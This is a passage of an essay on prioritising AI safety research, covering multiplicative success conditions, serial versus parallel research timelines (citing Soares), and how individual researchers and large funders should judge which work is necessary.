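This is compatible with Xu's rule that people should go where their effort makes the most difference. His example was a sum, though, and in a product, improving the weakest condition usually gains the most, but that condition may also be the hardest to improve. A team that could raise it only from 5% to 5.1% would do slightly better to raise one of the others from 90% to 92%.

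When success depends on many conditions all holding, there may be no single weak one to work on. Critch imagines people performing some operation with AI a million times, where any one of the operations could cause a disaster such as human extinction. To be 55% sure that all of them are safe, people need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one on average. Perfecting any one operation would hardly change the probability that all of them are safe, so people need a method that makes the whole class of operations safer.

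The order of the work can matter as much as its difficulty. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares distinguished research that many people can do at once from serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Twelve people can do twelve person-years of parallel research in one year, but three results that must come in sequence, at four years each, take twelve years however many people join. If AGI is fifteen years away, work on the first result has to start within three years for the third to be finished in time.

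Soares thinks alignment is limited by serial research, meaning work that has to be done in sequence, and he expects researchers to have at most a handful of years to finish it once early AGI exists. He therefore rejects the argument that work that speeds up AI is worthwhile as long as it advances alignment twice as much. He thinks people who accept that trade are giving up scarce time for work that more people could do later.

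Someone who picks the most valuable project each year could keep putting off a long sequence of projects, because the first ones may achieve nothing until the last is done. To avoid this, she has to value the first project by what the whole sequence could lead to. That value can justify starting early even if the sequence isn't strictly necessary. A question that takes a month to answer can wait, even if it is necessary.

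People can also shorten some sequences. Berg allowed researchers to start on a question using a best guess at the previous answer. If each of his first four questions takes three years, but a good enough guess is available after one, they can finish all four in six years instead of twelve. Rozendal and colleagues also reject the idea that people must settle their values before their strategy, and their strategy before they act. They recommend spreading people over several levels, partly because specialists can't easily move between them.

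### Who needs the stronger claim

A researcher choosing her next project usually doesn't need a claim of necessity. Because she is one of many, she can take everyone else's work roughly as given and estimate what her own would add. Her estimate will account for a required condition that is weak and neglected, provided she multiplies the conditions that combine multiplicatively. When she can't tell which condition is weakest, following Xu's advice to try several things is better than relying on a guess about the bottleneck.

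A funder who directs much of a field's money can't take the rest of the field's work as given, because her grants largely determine it. She needs a list of everything the goal requires so she can check whether someone is working on each item. If she leaves one out, she may spend a great deal on the others and achieve almost nothing.

The stronger claim matters most when small contributions achieve nothing by themselves. O'Brien and colleagues set apart eight areas that they think probably need larger programmes lasting several years, including protecting AI supply chains and finding information that a model has learned but that its outputs don't reveal. Suppose one of these areas needs at least $100 million to make any progress, and ten funders have $10 million each. If each funder considers only her own grant, she will sensibly spend it elsewhere, and the work will never begin, even if every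 path to safety depends on it. Good evidence that the area is necessary, or nearly so, would give the funders a reason to pool their money.
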